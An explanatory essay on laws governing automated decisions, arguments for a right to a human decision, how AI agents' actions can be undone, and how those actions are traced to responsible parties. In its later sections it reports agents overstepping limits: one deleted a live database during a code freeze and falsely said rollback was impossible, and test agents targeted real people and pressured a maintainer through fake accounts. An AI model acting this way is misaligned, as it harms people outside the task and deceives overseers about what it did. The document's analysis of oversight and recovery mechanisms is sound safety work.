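In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The change would replace the "right not to be subject to" an automated decision with a list of three grounds on which such decisions are allowed. These grounds are the existing exceptions to the right, but the change would also specify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.

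EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in jobs, credit and services, and human intervention a formality. In SPCR's *Stop the Council Compromise on Digital Omnibus!* (2026), eleven business federations supported the change, arguing that it would fit how modern services work and reduce legal uncertainty. They still wanted to keep the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision. The two sides therefore disagree much more about whether a human should make the decision than about whether one should be available afterwards.

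The new list of grounds may matter less than it seems. It would allow automated decisions "only where" one of the grounds applies, so it would still forbid all others without anyone having to invoke a right first. The change to the contract exception matters more. At present, Maria can argue that automation is not necessary because the bank employs loan officers who could assess her application, but this argument would fail under the Commission's proposal.

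The governments of the member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, have changed their position. Their first draft appeared to leave Article 22 unchanged, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A June 22 draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), seems to keep the existing right but adopt the Commission's change to the contract exception. If so, people would still have the right, but it would give them less in practice.

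The wording may have changed again before October 21, when the Council of the EU agreed the position announced in its *Digital rulebook* (2026). In the European Parliament, a joint committee draft from June largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier committee draft proposed, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Parliament should settle its position in February 2027, and only then can the two institutions negotiate, as Tomas Rudl explains in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Until they agree on a text and it takes effect, the existing Article 22 applies.

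### Britain, California and platform work

Britain has already gone further than the Commission proposes. On February 5, 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with four articles, 22A to 22D. Deployers can now automate most significant decisions if they provide safeguards, though tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data. The difference is clearest when a company could easily manage without automation. An employer with fifty job applicants might struggle to show that it needs software to reject them, but in Britain it no longer has to.

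California's privacy regulator instead lets people opt out of technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care. Someone who opts out can require the business to stop using the technology on their personal information, which comes closest to a right not to be processed by a machine. But the business can generally refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human who has authority to overturn the decision. Some hiring and work-allocation systems are also exempt if they work as intended and do not unlawfully discriminate. Many Californians may therefore have a right to human review instead, much like bank customers in Europe.

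The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, is stricter about the kind of decision that Uber's drivers faced. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, and it covers self-employed workers as well as employees. The worker does not have to ask for a human decision, and the directive makes no exception for decisions that a contract makes necessary. Member states have to write the directive into their own laws.

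| Law | Who may refuse, and when | What the deployer must do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Anyone facing a solely automated decision with significant effects, unless an exception applies | Have a human decide or, under the contract and consent exceptions, offer human review | In force, with changes proposed |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Anyone facing such a decision, but usually only after the software has made it | Inform the person, hear their objections and provide human intervention | In force since February 5, 2026 |
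| California's rules | Residents, when a business uses the technology for one of the listed decisions | Give notice, then honour the opt-out or offer a human appeal if an exception allows | Duties begin on January 1, 2027 |
| Platform Work Directive | Platform workers, before a platform restricts or closes their account | Have a human make the decision, and answer a request for review within two weeks | Deadline for national laws was December 2, 2026 |

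None of these laws specifies how long a human must spend on a case. A platform could employ one person to confirm hundreds of suspensions a day, and a driver who wanted to show that the human decision was a sham would need evidence of how that person worked.

### When the options are already fixed

A person may be free to refuse and still lack meaningful alternatives. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) develops this idea for decisions that shape a life, such as choosing a career. It starts from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's idea of "opting", which means making a choice that changes the person who makes it, is hard to reverse, and leaves behind a life the person might have had. She contrasted opting with converting, in which coercion moves someone into a new outlook, and drifting, in which someone enters a new life through inertia or a series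 of small steps.

Ji argues that AI can make conversion and drift look like opting. A system that ranks careers or assesses applicants needs a definition of success, and applying one turns merit into a score and need into a predicted cost. People then choose from the options the system presents. Their choice appears free from the outside, but they may have had no chance to question how the system produced those options or to discover what it left out. Offering more options would not solve the problem if they all rested on the same assumptions.

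One of Ji's examples is a security guard in Guangdong, China, who wrote poems between twelve-hour shifts. A chatbot praised his work and, over several months, offered him a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan. It told him where to meet an agent and sign. Nobody came, because the chatbot had made everything up. The guard could have stopped using it at any time, but he was pursuing a future that the chatbot had made seem possible.

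This is an extreme case, and the deception alone might explain the harm. Ji's second example involves no such deception. A student chooses computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, while AI is also reducing the simple programming work that new graduates used to do.

Parents, teachers and employers have always shaped what people think they can become, and Ji accepts that outside influence is unavoidable. But Ji argues that AI compresses a slow process of experiment and doubt into a single path that looks settled. The paper does not measure how often this happens. It would be hard to test, because a researcher would have to distinguish people a system had steered from people it had helped.

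Ji's argument applies quite well to legal opt-outs, though they are not its subject. Suppose Maria insists that a loan officer decide her application. If the officer has to use the same credit file, categories and minimum score as the software, her refusal changes only who applies the criteria. Her refusal is worth more if the officer can consider something the software ignores, such as a letter from a new employer. A driver who must either accept automated management or stop driving has even less choice.

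Ji thinks people with little money or support have the most to lose, because they have fewer alternatives and less room for mistakes. The proposed remedies include showing people other options before they commit, keeping records of the assumptions behind a recommendation, and offering second chances when a choice works out badly. These would help Maria more than an "opt out" button if the bank applied the same minimum score whether or not she opted out.

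### A right to a human decision

Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that people would have reason to refuse a machine's decision even if the machine were as accurate as a human expert. When a judge sentences someone to life in prison, or an insurer denies cover for a life-saving treatment, the person deserves a decision from somebody who appreciates what is at stake for them. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight of the decision. Leaving the decision to a machine withholds a basic form of respect, even if human experts would have reached the same conclusion.

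Susienka argues that people who hand over such decisions also damage their own dignity, because they give up responsibility and lose the ability to judge. The argument concerns roles that already carry duties to particular people, such as doctor and judge. Susienka concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and wants public debate to settle which ones.

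The argument is persuasive about a life sentence, but it is less clear that Maria is disrespected if software rejects her for a small loan. Human decisions can also lack the respect Susienka has in mind. Cigna's doctors, for example, reportedly denied claims too quickly to consider what each denial meant for the patient.

*A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), by the law professor Aziz Huq, considers four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision and finds that none supports it. The grounds are accuracy, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the need for reasoned decisions about individuals, and harm to others. Huq concludes that a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" would usually be a better way to deal with unfairness, discrimination and invasions of privacy. Susienka nonetheless lists Huq among the advocates of a right to a human decision.

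Suppose a bank's software wrongly rejects 5 of every 100 applicants who would have repaid, and its loan officers wrongly reject 10. An applicant who knows nothing else about her chances would double her risk of a wrongful rejection by insisting on an officer. An applicant might still be right to insist if she knows that her file contains a mistake, or that her circumstances are unusual in a way the software can't take into account.

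Good calibration also doesn't determine where the bank should set its cutoff for approving loans. Susienka points out that a lender may set up its system to turn away some low-risk borrowers to avoid more of the risky ones. Maria could object to that choice even if the scores were perfectly calibrated. A loan officer might also have to follow the policy, so Maria would need to reach whoever set it.

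Huq's proposed right to a well-calibrated decision is hard for someone who has already been harmed to use. Bauserman could show that he had not committed fraud, but he could not have shown from his own case that MiDAS was badly calibrated, because that would have required the results of many other cases, which the state held. The right therefore needs a regulator, auditor or court that can obtain the data. A right to a human decision is easier for one person to use, though the human may make worse decisions.

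The two rights can coexist. A regulator could require a bank both to test its software and to let applicants bring unusual facts to a human with authority to change the result. For sentencing and a few other grave decisions, Susienka's argument gives a reason to start with a human, even if that is slower. For routine decisions, it seems better to start with whichever method makes fewer serious errors and keep the human review, as long as a mistake does little harm before the review happens. That condition would often not be met when a driver is suspended.

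California's opt-out duties have not yet begun. Once they do, data on how people fare after opting out would be useful but easy to misread, because people who expect the software to reject them will have more reason to opt out than people who expect it to approve them. A low approval rate among those who opt out would therefore not necessarily mean that humans had treated them worse. A lender could get a fairer comparison by sending a random sample of applications to loan officers, then checking how many borrowers approved by each method repaid, though this would not show whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

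## Which machine actions can be undone

How much people can put right after an automated system acts depends on the kind of action it took. If Uber suspends a driver by mistake, it can reopen the account with one command. But the driver has lost weeks of fares and may have fallen behind on the rent.

### Four kinds of action

| Class | Meaning | Example | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Someone can return things exactly to how they were | An agent deletes a private file, and its owner restores it from a backup | Nothing, if nobody needed the file in the meantime |
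| Compensable | A second action makes up for the first at a known cost | An agent books the wrong flight, then cancels it | The cancellation fee |
| Pausable | Someone can hold the action before it takes effect | An email waits in an outbox for ten minutes | The delay |
| Irreversible | No later action can restore things or make up for the change | An agent sends a student's unpublished results to a journalist | The journalist has read them |

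"Pausable" describes what can be done before an action takes effect, while the other classes describe what can be done afterwards. An email can therefore be both pausable and irreversible.

Researchers disagree about how to classify sent emails. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) calls a sent email compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Anthropic gives emailing a customer as its example of an irreversible action. The classification seems to depend on the email's content, since a correction can fix a wrong meeting time but not a leaked diagnosis.

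Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for restoring things exactly:

1. A full record of the earlier state exists.
2. Whoever wants to restore it already has the authority to do so, without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A message in a group chat can meet the first two requirements and fail the third. The sender can delete it, and the chat will look as it did before, but people will remember what they read. Restoring a file can fail in a similar way. If a colleague looked for a contract while it was missing and told a client that none existed, restoring the file does not undo that conversation.

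### How often agents act irreversibly

In its study of how people use agents, Anthropic had its model Claude classify 998,481 tool calls by whether they were irreversible. About 0.8 percent, or roughly 8,000 calls, appeared to be irreversible.

A small percentage can add up over a long task. If every call independently had a 0.8 percent chance of being irreversible, the probability that a run of 100 calls contained at least one would be

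1 − 0.992^100 ≈ 0.55, or about 55 percent.

In practice the calls are not independent. An agent that answers complaints may email a customer in every run, while one that edits code may never email anybody. A run of 100 calls would contain 0.8 irreversible calls on average, but the share of runs containing any could be 5 percent, if those runs had 16 each, or 80 percent, if no run had more than one. The 55 percent figure is therefore only an illustration. It is also not an error rate, since the company presumably wanted to send most of its emails to customers.

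Waghmare and Sufi's catalogue of tools looks more worrying, because it labels 115 of 536 tools (21.5 percent) as irreversible. But it counts each tool once, however often agents use it, and an agent may read files hundreds of times for every payment it makes. The labels are also drafts. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools with AI assistance, only 75 ratings matched the catalogue, and 67 of the other 73 classed the tool's actions as harder to undo than the catalogue did.

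Anthropic labelled each call in isolation, which can miss harm that comes from a combination of calls. Suppose an agent reads a private file and then opens a web address that contains some of the file's text. Neither step appears to change anything, but the website's owner now has the text. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that treats web access as irreversible once an agent has read any data, unless the site is on an approved list. In recordings of 29 successful attacks on agents, the rule would have required approval before the harmful action every time, compared with 18 times for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes data.

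### Snapshots, delays and compensation

*GoEX* (2024) proposed that agents act first and people then check the results and undo any mistakes. Engineers have several methods for undoing an agent's actions, most of them borrowed from databases.

The simplest way to undo a machine's action is with a snapshot. The system copies the current state, confirms that the copy exists and lets the agent act. If the action was a mistake, someone writes the copy back. As *Parallax* (2026) acknowledges, this works only for things the system controls, so it can restore a local file but not recall an email.

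Restoring a snapshot can also destroy other people's work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's change every time. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, removed only the agent's edit. When both edits affected the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. The same problem arose in a database, where deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone had since added. A test that checked only whether the old state had returned would have counted this as a success.

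People may not be able to tell from an action's name whether a snapshot exists. When Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened a browser tab, Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain box, but Safari did not. All three browsers lost text in a more elaborate editor.

Delaying an action leaves time to stop it. Instead of sending a payment immediately, the agent puts it in an outbox. The system waits, checks that the payment is still authorised and up to date, and then sends it unless someone has cancelled it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a service that makes such a check at the last moment and uses an "idempotent" outbox, in which sending the same instruction twice has the same effect as sending it once. Pan recommends similar delays for deletion, where the system first hides a record and later erases it.

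A delay helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. Kaffes warns in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong* that this may take hours or days, so a ten-minute hold will end before many errors are noticed. Someone must also be able to pause the countdown. If Bauserman's objection had paused collection in Michigan, the agency would not have taken his tax refunds.

Compensating transactions are for actions that have already taken effect. The standard method is the saga, which Garcia-Molina and Salem described for databases in 1987. An agent arranging a conference trip might use it as follows:

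1. The system divides the trip into steps and pairs each with a compensating action. Booking a flight goes with cancelling it, and reserving a hotel room goes with releasing it.
2. The agent books the flight, then the hotel, and the system records each step.
3. The agent tries to register for the conference and finds that it is full.
4. The system works backwards through the record, releasing the room and then cancelling the flight.

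*POLAR* (2026) describes two approaches to undoing AI agents' actions. SagaLLM generates compensating actions when it sets up the task, while STRATUS has a separate "undo agent" that keeps a stack of everything done so far.

Undoing the steps in reverse order cannot recover the airline's cancellation fee, and some actions have no compensating action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that when several agents work at once, undoing one agent's steps may require coordination with the others. For example, if one agent cancels a hotel booking, a second agent may need to cancel the taxi it booked from there.

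Waghmare and Sufi count an action as compensable if the "principal", the person or organisation on whose authority it is undone, accepts the difference that remains. The principal may not be the person who bears that difference. An airline may consider a refund an acceptable remedy for a cancelled ticket even if the cancellation made the passenger miss a funeral.

### Rolling back an agent

Zhai and colleagues distinguish an agent's knowledge from its changes to the world. This knowledge is text in the agent's working memory, which a program can always cut back to an earlier point. The agent's changes to the world may be harder to undo.

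Suppose that a user changes the date of an event after an agent has booked the venue. Zhai and colleagues' method has three steps:

1. Find the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, which here is the booking.
2. Reverse or compensate for that action and everything after it, and use a fallback for anything irreversible.
3. Cut the agent's memory back to just before the booking, and have it make a new plan from the world as it now stands.

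In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, the results were about as good as starting over, and the agent wasted 14.6 times fewer steps. However, the published algorithm undoes actions in the order the agent took them. If the agent created a folder and then put a file in it, the algorithm would try to remove the folder first. A saga avoids this by undoing the most recent action first.

Restoring an agent's memory without undoing its actions creates a more serious problem. For example, an agent pays an invoice, the program crashes, and an engineer restores the agent from a checkpoint saved before the payment. The agent has no record of the payment, so it pays again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a security analysis that demonstrated double payment and found five kinds of checkpoint failure across five agent frameworks.

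*ACRFence* (2026) proposes keeping a log of irreversible actions outside the agent. When a restored agent tries to make a payment, another model compares the payment with the log. If it matches an earlier payment, the agent receives the earlier confirmation and no money moves. If the amount or recipient has changed, the system blocks the payment until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task. This prevents a second payment but does not undo the first.

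Few published designs include a way to undo an agent's actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed, and methods for undoing effects outside the system were rarer still. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Recovery was clearly visible in two of them, and monitoring records in 37. Companies may have unpublished recovery methods, but an affected person would have no way of knowing about them.

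### Knight Capital and the cancelled trades

Knight Capital was an American broker whose software routed customers' orders to stock exchanges. In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), that server still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. On August 1, a new type of order switched this function back on. It no longer detected when it had bought or sold enough shares, so it kept trading. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

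Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Knight also had no procedure for halting the router. While the router was still trading, staff tried to roll back the update by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. But the earlier state was no longer safe, because those servers also had the old function and the new orders were still coming in. They began to fail in the same way as the eighth.

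The market's rules limited some of the damage. After the "flash crash" of 2010, regulators had introduced circuit breakers that pause trading in a stock when its price moves sharply. In a statement that appears in CMS's *SEC* (2012), then SEC chair Mary Schapiro said the breakers had halted trading in some of the stocks.

Exchanges could also cancel "clearly erroneous" trades. The New York Stock Exchange identified irregular trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. *Latest Market Glitch Shows 'Trading Out of Control'* (2012) reports that a trade qualified only if its price was at least 30 percent above or below the opening price. For Wizzard Software, which had jumped from $3.50 to as much as $14.76, Mondo Visione gives the cutoff as $4.68, so a sale at $4.70 was cancelled while one at $4.60 stood.

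The line is arbitrary, but there are good reasons to have one. People who sold shares to Knight had done nothing wrong, and some had probably already spent the money on other shares. Cancelling every trade would have shifted losses from Knight's mistake onto them. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2012), the 2010 changes deliberately set clearer standards and reduced the exchanges' discretion to cancel trades, which let traders know sooner whether their trades would stand.

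Knight had to compensate for most of the remaining trades itself. It had bought many stocks at prices that its own orders had pushed up, and The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012) reported that Knight's losses seemed to come from selling them back for less. Knight ultimately lost over $460 million. The SEC also found that the price swings gave some other investors worse prices and some better ones. Selling the stocks Knight had bought did not reverse those effects.

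### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing it. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing, but it deleted the live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. He tried one and it worked, as he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduced. If he had believed the agent, the data might have stayed lost. Users therefore need a way to find out what they can recover without relying on the agent.

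A rollback could also have made it harder to find out what went wrong. According to Replit documentation quoted by The Stack, restoring an earlier version removes later edits, database changes and the context of the conversation with the AI. Anyone investigating a deletion should save that conversation before rolling back.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". The company began automatically separating test databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) points out that the snapshot, not the instruction to change nothing, protected Lemkin's data.

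### What it is worth to wait

People can estimate the value of being able to undo an action before they take it. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that a decision-maker who expects to learn more should be warier of an irreversible choice than a simple comparison of average gains and losses suggests. Making that choice now gives up the chance to use what they learn later. This holds even for someone who is indifferent to risk.

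Suppose an agent proposes to delete an old database. There is a 0.7 probability that nobody needs it, in which case deleting it gains the company 100. If someone does need it, deleting it loses the company 150. The agent could first ask every department, which would cost 5 and reveal whether anyone needs the database. Or it could make a backup, so that a mistaken deletion would cost only 10.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
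|---|---|---|
| Delete now, with no backup | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 | 25 |
| Ask first, then delete only if nobody needs it | 0.7 × 100 − 5 | 65 |
| Delete now, with a backup | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 10 | 67 |

Without a backup, asking first is worth 40 more than deleting now. With a backup, deleting now is slightly better than asking, assuming the backup always works and someone notices the mistake. If recovery succeeds less than about 95 percent of the time, and a failed recovery loses the full 150, asking first is better even with a backup.

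The calculation also changes if somebody else bears the loss. Suppose there is no backup, and a mistaken deletion costs the company 10 and its customers 140. The company's expected gain from deleting now is 67, the same as if the action were reversible, so it has no financial reason to ask first. It would have more reason to wait if it had to pay for its customers' losses.

### Requiring judgment before irreversible acts

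Liu (2026) argues in *LERA* that most automated systems act unless somebody interrupts them. LERA, which Liu expands as "Judgment–Governance Architecture", would instead block action by default. One layer judges whether the system may act at all, and a separate gate keeps every route to action closed until it receives that judgment. Rules and algorithms can contribute to the judgment, but Liu holds that, for now, responsibility for irreversible consequences must rest with people or institutions that people govern.

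The proposal suits the Replit case well. The code freeze was an instruction that the agent could disobey, whereas a gate outside its control would have kept it from reaching the database. There was also no hurry, since waiting for Lemkin's approval would have taken a few minutes.

However, a gate can guarantee that someone makes a judgment, but not that the judgment is good. Liu accepts this and treats the quality of judgment as a separate problem. Suppose the reviewer in the database example approves every harmless deletion but catches only some of the harmful ones. Asking the reviewer is still worth its cost of 5 if they catch more than one in nine harmful deletions. Most reviewers could probably do that when requests are occasional, but people who approve requests all day may stop reading them.

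The number of approval requests therefore matters. Waghmare and Sufi applied their approval rule, which covers compensable actions as well as irreversible ones, to 1,209 recorded runs that involved no attack. The rule would have required approval 1,904 times. Of the 770 runs in which the agent had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request. A rule covering only irreversible actions would require approval less often, but somebody would first have to classify the actions correctly.

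A person could not feasibly have approved Knight's orders one by one. At one second each, approving 4 million trades would have taken 46 days without sleep.

Waiting for human approval can itself cause irreversible harm. If an intruder is copying patient records from a hospital's server, software can disconnect the server in seconds, and staff can usually reconnect it later. If the software must wait ten minutes while someone finds the person on duty, the intruder may copy all the records, which can't be undone. Liu describes delay as a deliberate trade-off and argues that safety and accountability should come before speed when consequences are irreversible, but this overlooks such cases.

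Ghanem proposes making the human decision earlier. An accountable person defines an "action envelope", a set of actions that the machine may take at full speed because the organisation can reverse them quickly enough. People can halt the machine and later check a sample of what it did. Actions outside the envelope need approval, and if they can't wait for it, the machine may not take them. The hospital could let its software disconnect a server if staff had tested how to reconnect it, but require approval before the software erased one.

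The two proposals can be combined because Liu leaves open who makes the judgment. A hospital could treat the envelope as a judgment made in advance and use the gate to enforce its limits. Neither Liu nor Ghanem has tested whether this combination reduces harm. It seems better for actions that are urgent or too numerous to review, while individual approval is worth the delay for rare irreversible actions that can wait.

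Limits set in advance also need something to enforce them. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where its unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected the limit to any control that could stop the orders. Staff watched the account grow on a screen that did not show the limit.

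## How an action is traced to someone who must answer

Exchanges record which broker sends each order, so Knight Capital could hardly deny that the trades were its own. An AI agent's actions often carry no such label. Someone may find that a booking has changed or a file is missing without learning that an agent did it or who sent the agent.

### Seven stages of an action

Shi and DiFranzo follow a single action through seven stages and ask whether the records still connect it to people who can explain it and put it right. One of their examples is an airline's service agent. Suppose Priya asks such an agent to move her to an earlier flight. Her colleague Tom is on the same booking, so the agent moves him too. Tom arrives for the original flight and finds he no longer has a seat.

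1. Permission: someone authorises the agent to act within certain limits. Priya could speak for herself, but perhaps not for Tom.
2. Action: the agent makes the change that matters. Here it is one command among dozens that only looked things up.
3. Trace: the system keeps evidence of what happened. Ideally this includes Priya's request and the airline's policy at the time, as well as the command.
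4. Checkpoint: the system pauses before the change takes effect. A message asking "Shall I proceed?" would have achieved little, because Priya would have said yes. A message naming both passengers might have stopped her.
5. Validation: something other than the agent checks the change. A separate program could compare the passengers who had agreed to move with those the agent was about to move.
6. Recovery: the airline finds Tom another seat or compensates him.
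7. Contestation: Tom challenges the change, and someone with authority reviews it.

A break at any stage can leave Tom without an answer. The airline may have an excellent trace, but Tom never used the agent and has no reference number for what it did. Desk staff may see only that "the customer" changed the booking.

In Shi and DiFranzo's other two examples, the path breaks in different places. When a coding agent edits shared software, the record of its edits is usually very good and the team can restore the old version, but a colleague whose file it changed may have no right to a reply. When an agent works through a web browser, one login may give it access to several company systems, so an instruction to "update the project" could lead it to alter a coworker's record. Shi and DiFranzo assembled these examples from published descriptions of agents, so the examples illustrate how a path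 can break but not how often.

### What public documents describe

Shi and DiFranzo also checked how much of this path outsiders can see. Of the 63 public items they examined, 46 were research papers and the rest were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. In the table below, "tool mediation" means the tools an agent acts through. A validator is independent if it is separate from the agent or relies on meaningfully different evidence.

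| Function | Clearly visible | Partly visible | Unclear or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool mediation | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Monitoring traces | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| Checkpoint placement | 6 | 40 | 16 |
| Independent validator | 4 | 36 | 22 |
| Recovery | 2 | 38 | 22 |
| Contestability | 1 | 28 | 34 |

Three rows total 62 instead of 63 because the function did not apply to one item. Many documents fall in the "partly visible" column because they mention human review or rollback without explaining when the review happens or what the rollback can restore. The only clear case of contestability was a general framework for designing AI that people can challenge, not a description of an agent. Yet 30 of the 63 items clearly acknowledged that agents affect people other than their users.

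The audit measures what public documents describe, not the controls that companies have. One researcher did the main coding, without an independent second coder, and the sample favoured documents that detailed how agents run. Research papers also have little reason to describe a complaints desk, and an airline might explain its procedure in its conditions of carriage. The 17 items that were not research papers showed the same pattern, though that is a small number. Tom might therefore get an answer quite easily, but an airline choosing an agent from such documents usually could not tell whether he could.

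### Why logs are not enough

A log might record that the agent moved two passengers at 9:14 without showing whether Priya had authority over Tom's seat, which rule allowed the change, or who can reverse it. Shi and DiFranzo distinguish a trace, which records an event, from accountability evidence, which connects the event to a responsible party and to a procedure that can change the result. Keeping a log also does not create what Bovens calls a forum, which can use the log to question an actor.

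Somebody also has to read the log. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed another set of transcripts, which the company discovered in August while collecting material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. That set contained a fourth incident, from January, so Anthropic had had the evidence for about seven months without knowing what it showed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as serious, and says it has notified everyone affected.

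Keeping more records may also expose private messages or reveal how employees spend their day. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving people different views of the same record. An engineer could see every command, while Tom would see only the change to his booking, the reason for it, the company responsible and how to object. Both views would carry the same reference number, which would make it harder for the airline to give Tom an explanation that did not match the engineer's view. The airline would also have to keep the record long enough for Tom to find out what had happened and complain.

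Even a careful airline may not have all of the evidence:

| Organisation | Evidence it might have about Tom's seat |
|---|---|
| Developer of the AI model | Which version was running, and how it performed in tests |
| Supplier of the agent software | The sequence of commands and any errors |
| Airline, as deployer | Priya's request, the agent's permissions, and the policy on shared bookings |
| Supplier of the booking system | Confirmation of what changed, and when |

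Each organisation can do its own part properly and still leave a gap. The model's developer may publish its safeguards while the airline gives the agent too much access, or the booking supplier may discard the number an auditor would need to match the supplier's records with the airline's. Anthropic's four incidents involved a similar split between organisations. An outside partner had built the tests and a configuration error had connected them to the internet, so Anthropic had the transcripts while the partner presumably knew more about the error.

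The airline can require its suppliers by contract to keep their evidence and hand it over. Tom has no contract with those suppliers, so in practice he depends on the airline to ask for it.

### Identifying an agent and its principal

Tracing would be easier if agents carried something like a number plate. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers that would accompany an AI system's interactions and let others look up information about it. A delegation record adds whose authority the agent is using. South and colleagues (2025) describe one way of producing such a record, by extending the methods that websites already use for logins. In simplified form, it would work like this for Priya:

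1. Priya signs in and issues a digital credential that names the agent, what it may do and when its authority expires.
2. The agent presents the credential when it asks the booking system to change a flight.
3. The booking system checks the credential, refuses anything outside its limits and stores a copy.
4. Priya can revoke the credential at any time.

If the credential covered only Priya's seat, the booking system should have refused to move Tom. If it moved him anyway, the stored copy would help show that the error was in the booking system, not in Priya's request.

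Someone can have technical authority to act without having legal authority. Priya, for example, might have been able to select Tom's name on the screen without having any right to change his plans. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and that someone authorised it, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the authority was valid. Blycha and colleagues propose an independent register that ties each agent to at least one legal person, along with legal terms that software checks each time the agent acts. They are promoting their own design, and they list empirical validation as an open question. Requiring a known person or company to answer for each agent seems useful even without the rest of the design.

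Identifiers work less well for agents whose operators don't want to be found. Anthropic (2026) describes an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, to pressure him into changing his mind after he rejected its code. He could not have learned from an account name who was running the agent. A website could refuse agents without identifiers, and a registrar could keep the owner's name private unless a court asked for it. But the website would first have to recognise that an account belonged to an agent.

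### The AI Security Institute's test

In late July 2026, Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, was looking for software projects to help with when he noticed malicious code in a proposed change to one of them. He posted a public warning. Two accounts, both created by a single AI agent, insisted that the change was safe, and one of them pressed the project's maintainer to accept it. Their arguments made Demir wonder whether he had accused someone unfairly, according to a Reuters story published by Carrier Management (2026). He stood by his warning, and the maintainer rejected the change.

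The agent was taking part in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced models. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI had set the models a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and with the developers' misuse filters turned off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took actions outside the exercise that targeted real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and found no resulting harm.

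The maintainer's warning therefore came from a stranger who thought he had caught a human hacker. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and ended every run within an hour. It then informed GitHub, which hosted the project, and they worked together to notify the users the agent had interacted with. The maintainer was presumably among them, but Reuters could not reach the project's creator, so it is unclear what they heard or when.

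AISI could trace the action to Demir because it had the agent's records, but Demir had only the names of people who did not exist, so he could not have traced it back to AISI. If AISI had missed the traffic or said nothing, he would probably still believe he had beaten a human.

AISI published its account on August 4 without identifying Demir or the project. Reuters named both later that month. AISI and Anthropic each released a further analysis on October 23, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs.

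GitHub then suspended the fake accounts. AISI paused its riskiest security tests and searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported. By October 1 it had restricted internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run and resumed most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

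The lack of such monitoring is the hardest part of the incident to defend. "You just don't test without monitoring," Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. AISI admits that it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved, and that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the agents from succeeding. In effect, Demir provided the independent validation, unpaid and unaware that he was part of a test.

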